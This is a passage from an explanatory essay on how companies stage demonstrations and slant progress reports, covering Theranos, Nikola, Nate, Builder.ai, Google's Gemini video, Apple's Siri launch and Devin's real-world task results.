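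On 3 September 2026, Tesla started commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October, the agency began to evaluate a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. The petitioner's supporting evidence was three links to video footage (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). Clips chosen by a critic or a company can show that something happened, but not how often it happens.

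Independent reports from November 2026 are less favorable than the earnings call, though none establishes how safe the cars are. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reported eight crashes in roughly the Cybercab's first two months. We can't compare that record with human drivers' without knowing the miles driven and the severity of each crash.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a pseudonymous critic's analysis of the federal data, finds that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than miles driven, and counts five cases in which remote operators intervened. Investors who hear "unsupervised" may not expect remote operation, though it doesn't make a service fraudulent. The analysis also finds that crashes with airbag deployment in Tesla's supervised cars rose 186% off highways and 160% on highways in the first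 nine months of 2026, compared with the year before. Some of that increase reflects more driving, with more of it in cities.

Outsiders can't easily check either side's case. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) points out that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn from them. Waymo's record is much easier to judge because the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has compared it with that of human drivers.

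### Why work moves to where the boss is looking

None of this requires anyone to act in bad faith. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, built the standard economic model of an employee with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. (Milgrom is also the economist behind the argument about the salesman who discloses everything.)

In a simple example, an engineer has to smooth the ride, which the chief executive will feel, and improve how the car recognises pedestrians in unexpected places, which will probably make no difference on a short ride. The engineer is happy to work 40 hours a week for a salary and doesn't mind how those hours are split, so the manager can ask for 20 on each task. If the company then adds a small bonus for smoothness, every hour spent on pedestrians means giving up some of that bonus, so the engineer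 spends all 40 hours on smoothness, and perhaps a few more. If the company needs both tasks done, the bonus has made it worse off. The model thus explains why many firms pay fixed salaries even when they have good measures of output and employees who would respond strongly to incentives.

Usually the shift is only partial, because an engineer gets tired of one task or runs out of useful things to do on it. The general model covers this too. Let B be the value of the work to the company and C its cost to the employee, both of which depend on the effort spent on the visible task (1) and the hidden task (2). If the company can't measure the hidden task at all, and the employee doesn't mind risk, the best bonus rate for the visible task is

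α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more visible effort, and B₂ is the value of a little more hidden effort. The fraction compares how much harder an extra hour of hidden work gets as visible effort rises and as hidden effort rises. It equals the amount of hidden effort the employee drops for each extra unit of visible effort. Suppose an hour on smoothness is worth 1 to the company, an hour on pedestrians is worth 3, and an engineer drops half an hour of pedestrian work for every extra hour on smoothness. The formula gives 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, so the company should discourage extra work on smoothness. If the employee dislikes risk and the measure is noisy, the best rate moves closer to zero.

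A demonstration for an executive can work like a bonus even if nobody's pay depends on it, because the executive decides whether the project survives. A short ride is also much more likely to reveal false alarms than a failure to brake in a real emergency. Suppose a car wrongly triggers emergency braking 49 times in 1,000 miles and rightly triggers it once. On a 20-mile ride, the executive will feel about one false alarm on average, and the chance of a real emergency is only about 2%. If the engineers turn off emergency braking, the executive will probably have a smoother ride and almost certainly won't notice anything missing.

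Demonstrations don't always have this effect. In the model, the fraction can be negative, meaning work on the visible task makes the hidden one easier. Better recognition software would have given Uber's passengers fewer false alarms and also made it safer to let the car brake hard in a real emergency. The other way to smooth the ride is to have the car respond to less of what it detects, which is much quicker but can be dangerous. With months of work on recognition left and a ride for the chief executive approaching, a team has an obvious reason to choose the quicker way.

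The number of miles driven is another visible measure with hidden drawbacks. After the crash, Uber acknowledged in its safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". If managers focus on how far a car goes without human help, operators may hesitate to take control when they should.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also advise giving easily measured tasks to some people and hard-to-measure tasks to others, so that strong incentives for the measurable tasks don't take effort away from the others. At the time of the crash, Uber had done roughly the opposite by making its head of operations responsible for safety too. Afterwards it set up an independent safety department and hired experienced safety managers to lead it.

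### What executives hear between demonstrations

Executives could rely less on demonstrations if written reports were accurate, but studies of software projects suggest that they often aren't. In *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) studied 56 experienced project managers, who wrote biased reports 60% of the time. The bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so at least 40% of all the reports made a project look better than it was.

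The problem gets worse when news passes through several people. If bad news must go through three managers to reach an executive, and each independently has a 40% chance of softening it, it will arrive unsoftened only about 22% of the time. Managers also make honest mistakes, because they don't always know the true state of their own projects. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) models both sources of error and finds that together they can produce very large gaps between reported and true status, whose size depends heavily on how much the manager slants the report.

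Executives may get the least reliable reports on the projects they care about most. *Biased project status reports* (Anandasivam and Premm, 2009) describes a survey of 91 professionals who had worked on new systems in government agencies. These professionals were more likely to slant their reports if the project was large, important or short of controls. Uber's self-driving unit was large and important, and it lacked several basic safety controls.

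Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, reviewed 14 studies they had carried out over 15 years. In one, project managers said an executive's power over their careers strongly affected whether they made their reports sound better. In another, project managers were less willing to report the truth about a project that a senior manager had repeatedly championed. One interviewee said that telling an executive to kill such a project would be "career suicide". These findings come mostly from surveys and interviews about information technology projects, so their exact percentages may not apply to self-driving cars, though the motives probably do.

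The people who write a project's reports usually prepare its demonstrations too, and fear of cancellation could lead them to exaggerate progress in both. An executive who reads an optimistic report and then enjoys a smooth ride may still treat the ride as independent evidence, because a moving car seems harder to fake than a paragraph in a report.

Sending in auditors doesn't always help. Keil and colleagues found cases in state government where aggressive auditing made staff more defensive, which led to more misreporting and then to closer scrutiny. They recommend asking people at several levels of the organisation and comparing their answers. At Uber, that would have included the operators in the cars. A couple of days before the crash, one of the lead operators sent the head of the unit a long email about how the unit was running the programme. Operators complained that their feedback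 changed nothing, and their biggest complaint was having to work alone.

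## How did Theranos and other companies use demonstrations to hide failures from investors?

Companies can hide failures more easily from outside investors than from their own chief executives. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, could have asked the company's operators how the cars were doing, but outside investors usually need a company's permission to talk to its staff. Theranos is the best-documented case of hiding failures from investors, because its emails and testimony from former employees came out in two criminal trials, each nearly four months long.

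Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003. She said its technology could run fast, accurate and cheap tests on a drop of blood from a finger prick instead of tubes drawn from a vein. Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani joined in 2009, later became president, and oversaw the laboratory that tested patients' blood. In the autumn of 2013 the company began offering tests to the public at Walgreens pharmacies, and then sold shares to new investors.

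### A visit to Theranos

Much of the public detail about these visits comes from Daniel Edlin, a project manager who testified for the prosecution in October 2021 at Holmes's trial. KTVU's *Elizabeth Holmes trial* reported that he and his colleagues set up machines for investors, board members and other important guests. The procedure varied, and some guests saw only part of it.

In the fullest version of Theranos's demonstration, staff pricked the guest's finger in a room with one of the company's machines and collected a little blood in a small tube. The machine was either an Edison, the only Theranos device that ever tested patients' samples, or a "minilab", which was still in development.

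The machine then ran a "null protocol", a program that analysed nothing but made the machine appear to be working on the blood. Staff had taken the sample elsewhere. CBS News' *Theranos Trial* describes an email telling laboratory workers to "hand-off" finger-prick samples so that the lab could process them. In the lab, staff secretly ran some of the guests' samples on other manufacturers' machines, according to the appeal court's opinion, Nguyen's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025).

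A software developer had suggested adding a "demo app" to the machines and said it "shields protocol failures from the client". According to the blog Prison Professors, a prosecutor asked Edlin whether a machine that had hit an error and could not return a result would still appear to be working, and he answered, "Right."

Some guests later received results, and staff sometimes adjusted these too. In a 2013 email copied to Holmes, managers told Edlin to change or remove certain results from demonstrations. In June of that year, according to Awesome Capital (2021), Theranos ran real tests on one person's blood, first in New York and then at its California laboratory, and the two results disagreed. "The discrepancy will be a problem," Holmes wrote to colleagues, and asked whether they could correct for it. Daniel Young, a Theranos executive, told Edlin to change the reference ranges, the values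 that a report treats as normal.

A laboratory with a new kind of machine may legitimately need new reference ranges, but it should work them out from the results of many healthy people, not from one guest whose results look odd.

A machine running a null protocol looks the same whether or not it can test blood, so visitors could not learn from watching it whether it worked. If the results were accurate but came from another manufacturer's machine, they were evidence only that the other machine worked. Tesla's film showed that a car could drive one route once, but a Theranos guest who went through all these steps had no evidence that the Edison could complete even one test.

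### What the laboratory knew

While Holmes ran the company, Theranos developed 300 tests for small samples, but only twelve ever ran on its Edison device. The laboratory used other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified, for the rest of its work. Several investors testified that Holmes and Balwani had led them to believe that Theranos used only its own devices, and that knowing the truth would have affected their decisions.

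The Edison also did badly at the few assays it performed. Erika Cheung ran the laboratory's quality controls, in which a technician tests the machine on a sample whose correct value is known and checks that the result falls within an acceptable range. She testified that the Edison often failed these checks, and put the failure rate across the system at about one in four.

That doesn't mean a quarter of patients got wrong results. Under cross-examination, Cheung agreed that control samples are not patient samples and that the laboratory could not release patients' results while a failure was unresolved, according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Erika Cheung Testimony & Transcripts*. She still thought the devices were highly unreliable, because failures kept occurring across many different tests.

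Theranos showed regulators something similar to what it showed guests. Laboratories have to take proficiency tests, which are meant to be a neutral check on their accuracy. Mark Pandori, one of the company's laboratory directors, testified that Theranos ran these tests on other manufacturers' machines while running patients' samples on its own devices. When the laboratory ran the same tests on both, the results differed enough to make him doubt the Theranos device.

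Employees raised such concerns at the time with Holmes and Balwani, who dismissed them or blamed something other than the device, and pushed staff to move more tests onto the Edison.

Kingshuk Das, who became a laboratory director in March 2016, reviewed the 2014 and 2015 quality data and concluded that the Edison was unsuitable for clinical use. Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Kingshuk Das* records that Theranos voided some 50,000 to 60,000 Edison tests. Das told Holmes that the instruments seemed never to have worked, and she attributed the poor results to failures of laboratory control. Earlier warnings from staff are better evidence of what she knew when she was selling shares in 2013 and 2014, because Das did his review after those sales.

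### The defence's account

Questioned by Holmes's lawyer, Kevin Downey, Edlin gave more innocent explanations for many of these practices, The Almanac reported. He said the null protocol was for guests who only wanted to see the machines or graphics and were not having blood drawn. He said the demo app also responded to different visitors' requests. He answered "Of course not" when asked whether he or anyone else had been trying to deceive visitors.

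There was also an explanation for taking samples to the laboratory. The demonstration followed the procedure customers would get when Theranos opened in Walgreens, where staff would prick customers' fingers and ship the blood to a laboratory. This procedure was public, since a Wall Street Journal reporter had gone through it and written an admiring article about it.

The explanation for the null protocol is plausible for guests who gave no blood, since they could hardly have expected a result, and carmakers do let people sit in cars with the engine off. It doesn't cover guests who gave blood and, as Judge Nguyen's opinion describes, were led to believe that the machine in front of them was testing it. A reporter who is told that blood goes to a laboratory still doesn't know whose machines are there. A guest's wish to look at the graphics is a weak reason to hide a failure.

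Edlin's denial is better evidence about him than about Holmes, because he could have helped to stage a misleading demonstration in good faith. The defence itself stressed that he had little technical knowledge and relied on the company's scientists, according to Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Daniel Edlin*.

Downey also produced emails from Melissa Givens, a doctor with the US Africa Command, who wrote that an Edison tested in Cameroon, Uganda and South Sudan "seemed to function well in the environment". This helped counter the claim in an internal email that the machines would shut down in extreme temperatures, but it did not show that their results were accurate.

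### One of seven kinds of misstatement

Prosecutors accused Holmes and Balwani of misleading investors in seven ways, and demonstrations were only one of them. The table draws on Nguyen's summary of the evidence.

| Subject | What investors heard or saw | What came out at trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The device | It gave fast, accurate results | It often failed quality checks |
| Finances | In one investor's documents, a projected profit of $230 million by the end of 2015 | Theranos reported total income of about $1.9 million for 2015 |
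| Demonstrations | A machine that seemed to be testing the guest's blood | The machine was running a null protocol |
| Walgreens | The partnership was expanding | Walgreens was cutting the number of stores that would offer the tests |
| The US military | The military was using the technology in the field | The military never treated anyone on the battlefield with it |
| Other manufacturers' machines | Theranos ran every test on its own devices | Only twelve assays ever ran on the Edison |
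| Drug companies | Favourable reports carried the logos of Pfizer and others | Holmes had added the logos herself, without permission |

Holmes's jury convicted her of conspiring to defraud investors and of defrauding three investors who bought shares in 2014. It could not reach a verdict on the charges involving three who bought in 2013, and it acquitted her of defrauding patients. Balwani's jury convicted him on all twelve counts, including those involving patients. The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155, and ordered them to pay $452 million in restitution.

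The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld all of this in February 2025. In December it issued an amended opinion with the same outcome and refused to rehear the case. The judges agreed with the defence that some of the laboratory directors' testimony was expert opinion, which the trial court should have screened more carefully, but they found the errors harmless. The error over Das's testimony was harmless partly because prosecutors could prove the other kinds of misstatement without showing that the device was unreliable.

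Balwani then asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and his petition went to the justices' conference of 28 September 2026 (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Ramesh Sunny Balwani, Petitioner v. United States*, 2026). The Court declined to hear it (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*). Holmes has reportedly been approved to move to a halfway house in August 2027 (Faheid, *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*, 2026).

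We can't tell from these rulings how much money the demonstrations brought in. Investors heard several of these claims at once, and a juror who thought the null protocol was harmless could still have convicted Holmes over the logos or the projected profits. Witnesses said that the drug companies' apparent endorsement and the belief that Theranos ran tests only on its own machines mattered to them. In 2015 the media owner Rupert Murdoch, who invested in Theranos, asked Holmes about a demonstration finger-prick test he had taken, because he had never received the results. He was still interested in joining the board. Studies of how investors choose are a better guide to the effect of demonstrations than verdicts are.

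The company's motive is easier to see. In November 2013, Balwani told Holmes that Theranos had $15 million left. It was spending up to $2 million a week, so the cash could run out in under eight weeks. Like the managers of Uber's self-driving unit, Holmes and Balwani needed someone else's approval to keep going.

### Nikola's hill

In January 2018 Nikola, an American company developing hydrogen-electric trucks, posted a video of its Nikola One travelling along a desert road. The truck could not move under its own power, so a crew had towed it to the top of a long, gentle slope and let it roll.

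Hindenburg Research, an investment firm that stood to profit if Nikola's share price fell, revealed this in September 2020, a few months after Nikola went public. It also rolled an ordinary car down the same road in neutral and reported a top speed above 50 mph. Nikola replied that it had described the truck only as "in motion" and had never said it was moving under its own power.

Viewers as suspicious as the buyers in Grossman's apple example might have wondered why the caption didn't say "driving", but few people read captions that suspiciously, especially when the video shows a moving truck.

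Nikola effectively conceded in 2020 how the truck in its video had moved. In October 2022 a jury convicted the company's founder, Trevor Milton, of one count of securities fraud and two of wire fraud. As with Theranos, the demonstration was only part of the case, and prosecutors also accused Milton of lying about orders, hydrogen production and a pickup truck. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison, but he stayed free during his appeal, and President Trump pardoned him in March 2025.

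### Nate's shoppers

Nate was a shopping app marketed as using AI to complete purchases on almost any online store. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million while telling investors that the app worked without human intervention except in unusual cases. According to the indictment, the app automated effectively none of its purchases, and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed them by hand.

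If the allegation is right, Nate is an awkward case for Gruber's ranking of "realness", which gives the most credit to products that anyone can install. Investors could download the app and order from any shop as often as they liked, and everything might arrive on time. They would then have good evidence that Nate could buy things, but almost none about whether people or software filled in the forms.

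This matters to investors because software can handle a million orders for not much more than it costs to handle a thousand, while the cost of contractors grows with the number of orders. Investors needed to know the automation rate, the share of purchases completed without a person. Prosecutors said Saniger restricted access to that figure even inside the company.

### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

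After cases like these, people are quick to believe that a failed AI company secretly used human workers in place of AI. When Builder.ai, which sold app development, went bankrupt in 2025, news outlets reported that it had used 700 engineers in India to pose as AI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”* found that this was wrong, a week after the newsletter had itself repeated the claim.

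Former engineers at the company said a team of about 15 had built a working code generator called Natasha CodeGen. It sent tasks to OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude language models, ran tests on the code they returned, and submitted only the code that passed.

The rumoured deception would also have been a strange way to fake an AI in 2024, because a person who takes half an hour to write some code can't easily pass for a chatbot. If managers had told 700 people to answer within three minutes using any tool they liked, those people would probably have used a language model.

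Builder.ai sold a separate service in which 500 to 1,000 outsourced developers in several countries built apps for customers, which is probably where the number in the viral claim came from. In 2021, the company had openly advertised Natasha as working with a "network of geeks". The Financial Times traced the claim to a post on X by a cryptocurrency enthusiast with no record of reporting.

Although former engineers have an obvious interest in showing that their work was real, their account is detailed, and the company's 2024 videos show a log of the system generating code. The videos also contain a cut that skips a few minutes of waiting, which is a common kind of staging used to hide how slow a product is.

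The more serious allegation concerned Builder.ai's revenue. The Financial Times reported that the company had cut its estimate of 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million and would restate its 2023 sales from $180 million to roughly $45 million. An investor could have watched an honest demonstration of Natasha and still believed that the company had four times its real revenue. None of the three engineers who discussed the collapse with The Pragmatic Engineer had noticed warning signs. The newsletter pointed to Microsoft's investment as one reason for confidence, and one engineer had trusted the leadership partly because the chief executive had won an entrepreneurship award.

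### A safety plan at Figure AI

Companies also show investors plans. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, sued the company in federal court, alleging that it had fired him for raising safety concerns. He said he had warned that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull.

Gruendel alleges that Figure presented a safety plan to two prospective investors, who went on to invest, and then gutted the plan in the same month the funding round closed. Figure said that it had dismissed him for poor performance, that his allegations were false, and that it would discredit them in court.

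If Gruendel is right, the investors may have seen a genuine plan for work the company intended to do at the time. In that case, no check on the day would have caught the problem. The investors would have needed a right to hear about later changes, or an agreement to pay part of the money only once the safety work was done. The change could also have been innocent, since companies often rewrite plans after a funding round, and a shorter plan isn't necessarily worse.

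### The checks that investors went without

Theranos controlled the room, the machine, the software and what happened to the blood, and Nikola chose the road. If the prosecutors are right, Nate controlled little except the one figure that would have exposed it. But the founders weren't the only people who knew these secrets. Laboratory staff knew about the Edison, a crew knew about the hill, and hundreds of contractors would have known who was placing Nate's orders. Investors might have learned more from a few private conversations with junior staff they chose themselves than from another demonstration.

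Some Theranos investors had reports with drug companies' logos on them, which gave them reason to think someone else had already checked the technology. A call to Pfizer might have corrected that. Shane Weber, a Pfizer scientist, had reviewed the technology in 2008 and concluded that it was not ready for clinical use, according to Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Shane Weber*. His review was limited, and the technology could have improved afterwards, but Pfizer could also have told investors that it had not validated the technology and had done no meaningful business with Theranos since.

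James Mattis, the general who then ran US Central Command, proposed a side-by-side military trial of the Theranos device, a better test than a demonstration. Nobody completed the trial while he was in command. After retiring, he joined the board and invested about $85,000 of his own money without the trial's result, as Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *James Mattis Testimony & Transcripts* recounts. He had no scientific training, and Holmes was at first his main source of information.

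A much smaller trial would probably have been enough. Suppose an investor had brought ten control samples with known values and insisted on watching an Edison analyse them, with no demo app. If each had a one in four chance of failing, as Cheung's estimate suggests, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

or about 94%. It would be lower if failures clustered on a few bad machines and Theranos chose a good one. Theranos might also have refused, perhaps by saying that it had to protect trade secrets, and the investor would then have had to decide what to make of that.

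Walgreens learned a good deal about Theranos without access to the laboratory. It cut back the number of stores partly because so many customers were having blood drawn from a vein, when the attraction of Theranos was the finger prick. An investor could have found some evidence of this by visiting a few pharmacies and asking customers how staff had taken their blood.

Inspectors from the federal agency that oversees blood-testing laboratories arrived unannounced at Theranos's laboratory in late 2015 and found quality-control failures on both the Edison and the modified machines. They concluded that the laboratory's practices put patients in "immediate jeopardy".

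## How have AI companies staged product launches?

Theranos could keep its machines in rooms it controlled, but a company that launches a product eventually has to let customers use it. They can then check whether it does what the launch video showed. In the software launches below, customers' wait to try what they had seen ranged from a few days to more than two years.

### Google's Gemini video

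On 6 December 2023 Google used a video called "Hands-on with Gemini" to introduce Gemini, a family of AI models that can take in images as well as text. In the video, a person at a table draws, plays games and does a magic trick while a voice, speaking for the model, comments on the action as it happens. The voice recognises a duck as the person sketches it and follows a ball of paper hidden under moving cups. The video reached a million views in about a day, according to TechCrunch.

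Google's staff filmed the footage for the Gemini video, picked out still frames and typed questions about them, so Gemini had not watched any of it live. Bloomberg was the first to report this. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a guide for developers that Google published on the day of the launch, included many of the real prompts. TechCrunch compared them with the video.

| Scene | What viewers saw | What Google gave the model |
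| --- | --- | --- |
| Rock, paper, scissors | A hand makes the gestures in silence and the voice names the game | Photos of all three gestures at once, a typed question, and the words "Hint: it's a game" |
| Planets | Someone asks if sketches of the Sun, Saturn and Earth are in the correct order | The same question, plus an instruction to consider the distance from the Sun |
| Cups and ball | The voice keeps track of the ball as the cups move | Written rules, two worked examples of a swap, then photos of a new swap |

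The extra help affected Gemini's answers. When Google's staff showed it the photo of a fist by itself, it described a person knocking on a wooden door. Chen also admitted that the model sometimes lost track of the ball when somebody swapped two empty cups. The guide had no explanation of the duck scene, so TechCrunch's reporter doubted that scene too.

Google disclosed some of its staging. The video opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout". The description below it said that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the model's answers, and linked to the guide, but viewers had to click "more" to see this, according to Kelley Drye's *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry*. These disclosures concerned only time, so a viewer who read every word on the screen would still have thought that the video showed a real conversation sped up, when the model had received different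 inputs from the ones shown.

Two Google executives defended the video. Sissie Hsiao, who ran Google's assistant products, called it "completely real" and said that all the prompts and responses were real (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). That seems right about the responses but is hard to accept about the prompts, since the planets question viewers heard was shorter than the one in Google's guide. Oriol Vinyals, a research executive at Google DeepMind, said that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like" and was meant to inspire developers. He also showed that Gemini could answer the planets question without the hint about the Sun, though only after being told that it was an expert on planets.

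Vinyals's defence resembles the one Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy gave for the 2016 film and has the same weakness, because "hands-on" suggests something that already exists. TechCrunch thought nobody would have minded if the video had opened with a statement that it was a stylised version of the researchers' tests.

The National Advertising Division (NAD), the American advertising industry's own watchdog, later asked whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to speech and video, and how fast. In September 2024 Google agreed to unlist the video, removing it from search results, and to show it only alongside the guide. By then the video was nine months old and had presumably already received most of its views. The watchdog did not judge the claims on their merits, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video*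 (2024).

Google has since labelled some demonstrations more clearly. Its page for Google DeepMind's *Project Astra*, a prototype assistant that processes video from a phone's camera, states that staff recorded every demonstration in one continuous take and in real time. The label covers cuts and speed, but not how many takes staff recorded.

### Siri in 2024

In Apple's case, the question was whether the product existed at all. In June 2024, at its annual developers' conference, Apple showed a new version of its voice assistant, Siri, that could use the personal information on a phone. Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* describes Siri answering "when does my mom's flight land?" by combining information from several apps. Apple presented this in a polished video and did not let journalists see it running. It then made the new Siri a main selling point of the iPhone 16, which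 had few other big changes.

Accounts differ widely on how much of Apple's 2024 Siri demonstration worked. A former employee told The Information that the demonstration surprised members of the Siri team because they had never seen working versions of the features. According to BGR's *Report Reveals Behind-The-Scenes Drama Over Fake Siri Demo At WWDC 2024*, the same person said that the only new feature from the demonstration switched on in Apple's test phones was a coloured ribbon that pulsed around the edge of the screen. Bloomberg reported that Apple had a "barely working prototype". Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, denied that the demonstration was vaporware. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by 9to5Mac, he said Apple had been "filming real working software with a real large language model".

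All three accounts could be true. A small group may have had a prototype that was good enough to film while most of the Siri team had only the ribbon. In that case, the video was honest evidence that a prototype existed, and the trouble began when Apple advertised the features to people who would expect them to work every day.

In March 2025 Apple indefinitely delayed new Siri features and withdrew an advertisement for them. Robby Walker, who ran Siri, told staff that the technology worked properly only between two-thirds and 80% of the time, according to *Apple’s Siri chief calls AI delays ugly and embarrassing, promises fixes* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. An owner who made ten such requests a day would see two or three fail on average. A film crew could still easily record a success, because even at two-thirds, at least one of three takes would work 96% of the time.

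At that meeting Walker showed his staff Siri finding his driving licence number on command. When Federighi installed a test version on his own phone, weeks before its planned release, he was shocked to find that many of the advertised features didn't work, including looking up a driving licence number, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Tsai (2025) in *Why Apple Still Hasn't Cracked AI*. The two men may have used different builds, but their results probably differed in large part because Walker was giving a demonstration and Federighi was using his phone.

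### What did the promise do to the engineering?

Walker told his staff that the delay was especially "ugly" because Apple had shown the features before they were finished. Two pieces of evidence suggest that the early promise also made the software worse, though this is harder to establish than the embarrassment.

Apple's engineers split Siri's infrastructure in half, leaving old code to handle jobs such as setting alarms and writing new code for requests that used personal data. According to the Bloomberg extract quoted by Tsai, Apple thought this awkward fix was necessary to release the new features as soon as possible, but it caused delays. Employees said that individual features could look good, but that the software failed when they merged the code and tested the pieces together. A team working this way can have something to show at every internal review and still be far from having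 a finished product.

Federighi said in Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (June 2025) that Apple had planned two designs for the new Siri. The first was working as the conference approached, and Apple was confident that it could release it by December 2024 or spring 2025. Engineers spent months improving it, then concluded that it would never be good enough and moved to the second design. If Apple had promised nothing, it could have switched as soon as the first design began to look doubtful. The public date gave it a reason to keep going, but Federighi did not say that this was why it did, and engineers also persist with failing designs for other reasons.

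Apple would probably have been late even without the video. *How Apple Fumbled Siri's AI Makeover* (Tsai, 2025) quotes The Information, which blamed years of dysfunction and clashes between Apple's AI and software groups, and the New York Times, which reported that the finance chief had cut back an increase in the budget for AI chips. Both problems predated the video. Competition from ChatGPT would also have rushed the engineers without any pressure from marketing.

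The promise put only limited pressure on Apple, which did not release the advertised software while it was failing a fifth to a third of the time. Federighi raised his concerns with other executives, and they chose to delay it. This was a fairly good outcome compared with Uber's planned ride for its chief executive, because nobody got hurt, though customers lost some money on phones they might not otherwise have bought.

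### The $250 million settlement

Those customers brought a class action accusing Apple of promoting AI features that did not exist. On 5 May 2026 Apple agreed to settle for $250 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covers roughly 36 million iPhones bought in the United States between the day of the demonstration and 29 March 2025, according to an AFP report carried by CTV News. The complaint cited a Morgan Stanley survey in which an enhanced Siri was the feature prospective buyers most looked forward to. The NAD, which had looked at the Gemini video, had separately concluded that Apple wrongly suggested the new Siri was "available now".

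According to Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026), the buyers' lawyers told the court that they knew of no earlier case about false advertising of AI in such a prominent campaign. A judge approved the settlement in July, and Miller's *Apple Siri settlement* (2026) put the maximum payment at $95 per device. In November the lawyers estimated that claimants would probably get at least $61 per phone unless claims jumped sharply, with no payments before 2027, according to Lake's *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (2026). At $61 each, $250 million would pay for about 4.1 million phones, or 11% of those eligible, even before legal costs, so most owners have apparently not filed claims.

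Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the June 2024 video showed working software.

### Siri's second launch

Apple announced its new Siri again in June 2026, this time built in partnership with Google. Developers could install it immediately, with a public beta due in July and the finished version in the autumn, according to Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late*.

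Apple also changed how it filmed the demonstrations. In many of them, a presenter held a phone and spoke to it or pressed buttons while a second camera showed the phone responding in real time. Apple still recorded them in advance and could choose among takes, but they looked much more like evidence of working features than the 2024 video had, according to *Apple’s WWDC AI demos looked more real after $250M false ad settlement* (2026).

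More importantly, outsiders could check Apple's claims. In Cult of Mac's *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple’s claims* (2026), a reviewer installed the developer beta and repeated the three biggest demonstrations with questions about his own life. He replaced Apple's World Cup dinner with a request for dishes inspired by a baseball game between Cleveland and Cincinnati, and its plans for a workshop with a comparison of two computer brochures from the 1980s. Siri did nearly all of this about as well as it had for Apple.

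Siri also made mistakes that a company would leave out of a launch video. It missed a singer's upcoming festival appearance. It remembered a dessert that the reviewer had made a month earlier but dated it to six years ago, and it reported "two" computers in a spreadsheet that listed 49. When he repeated a demonstration of Siri identifying a place from a picture, it mistook a building in Athens, Ohio, for one in Athens, Georgia. Techlicious' *Is the New Siri Really Better?*, based on a couple of weeks with the beta, likewise found that Siri had clearly improved but that a couple of headline features were disappointing.

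Apple released the finished version in September 2026, 27 months after its first demonstration. *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that the technology journalist David Pogue tried 125 requests and was impressed. None of these reviewers measured a failure rate comparable with Walker's figures, and people who install early betas tend to like new gadgets. Still, the reviewers chose their own questions and reported the failures they found, and the features mostly worked as demonstrated.

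### Devin's freelance job

Siri answers one request at a time, whereas a coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software by itself) may work for hours. A launch video can show only a small part of that work, which makes it much harder for a viewer to judge whether the agent finished the job.

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. One of its videos, "Devin's Upwork Side Hustle", suggested that Devin could earn money doing jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork. In April Carl Brown, a veteran programmer with a YouTube channel called Internet of Bugs, argued that Devin had not done the job in the advertisement, and that some of the errors it was shown fixing were in code it had written itself. The person who posted the job then released a video supporting Brown, according to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software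 engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*.

People outside Cognition could point out that the customer wanted something different only because the company used a real customer's job for the video instead of inventing a task.

Outsiders could not buy Devin until December 2024, when it went on sale for $500 a month. Three data scientists at Answer.AI, a research laboratory, then gave it 20 tasks and published the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). They counted 14 failures, three successes and three inconclusive results. TweakTown's headline gave a failure rate of 85%, which counts the inconclusive results as failures. Three successes in 20 tasks are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

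Two of the three successes were the team's first two attempts, and only one of the next 18 tasks clearly succeeded. If every task had a 15% chance of success, the first two would both succeed about one time in 44. A likelier explanation than luck is that the first tasks suited Devin better. The team saw it connect software services competently and then struggle with work that seemed simpler. Anyone who had stopped after the first two tasks, or had watched only a film of them, would have thought very highly of Devin.

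An engineer at Liquid AI, another AI company, got similar results. *Testing Devin* (tuliren, 2024) describes ten tasks on the company's chat application. Devin fully completed only the simplest one and partly completed another, for $212 in usage charges.

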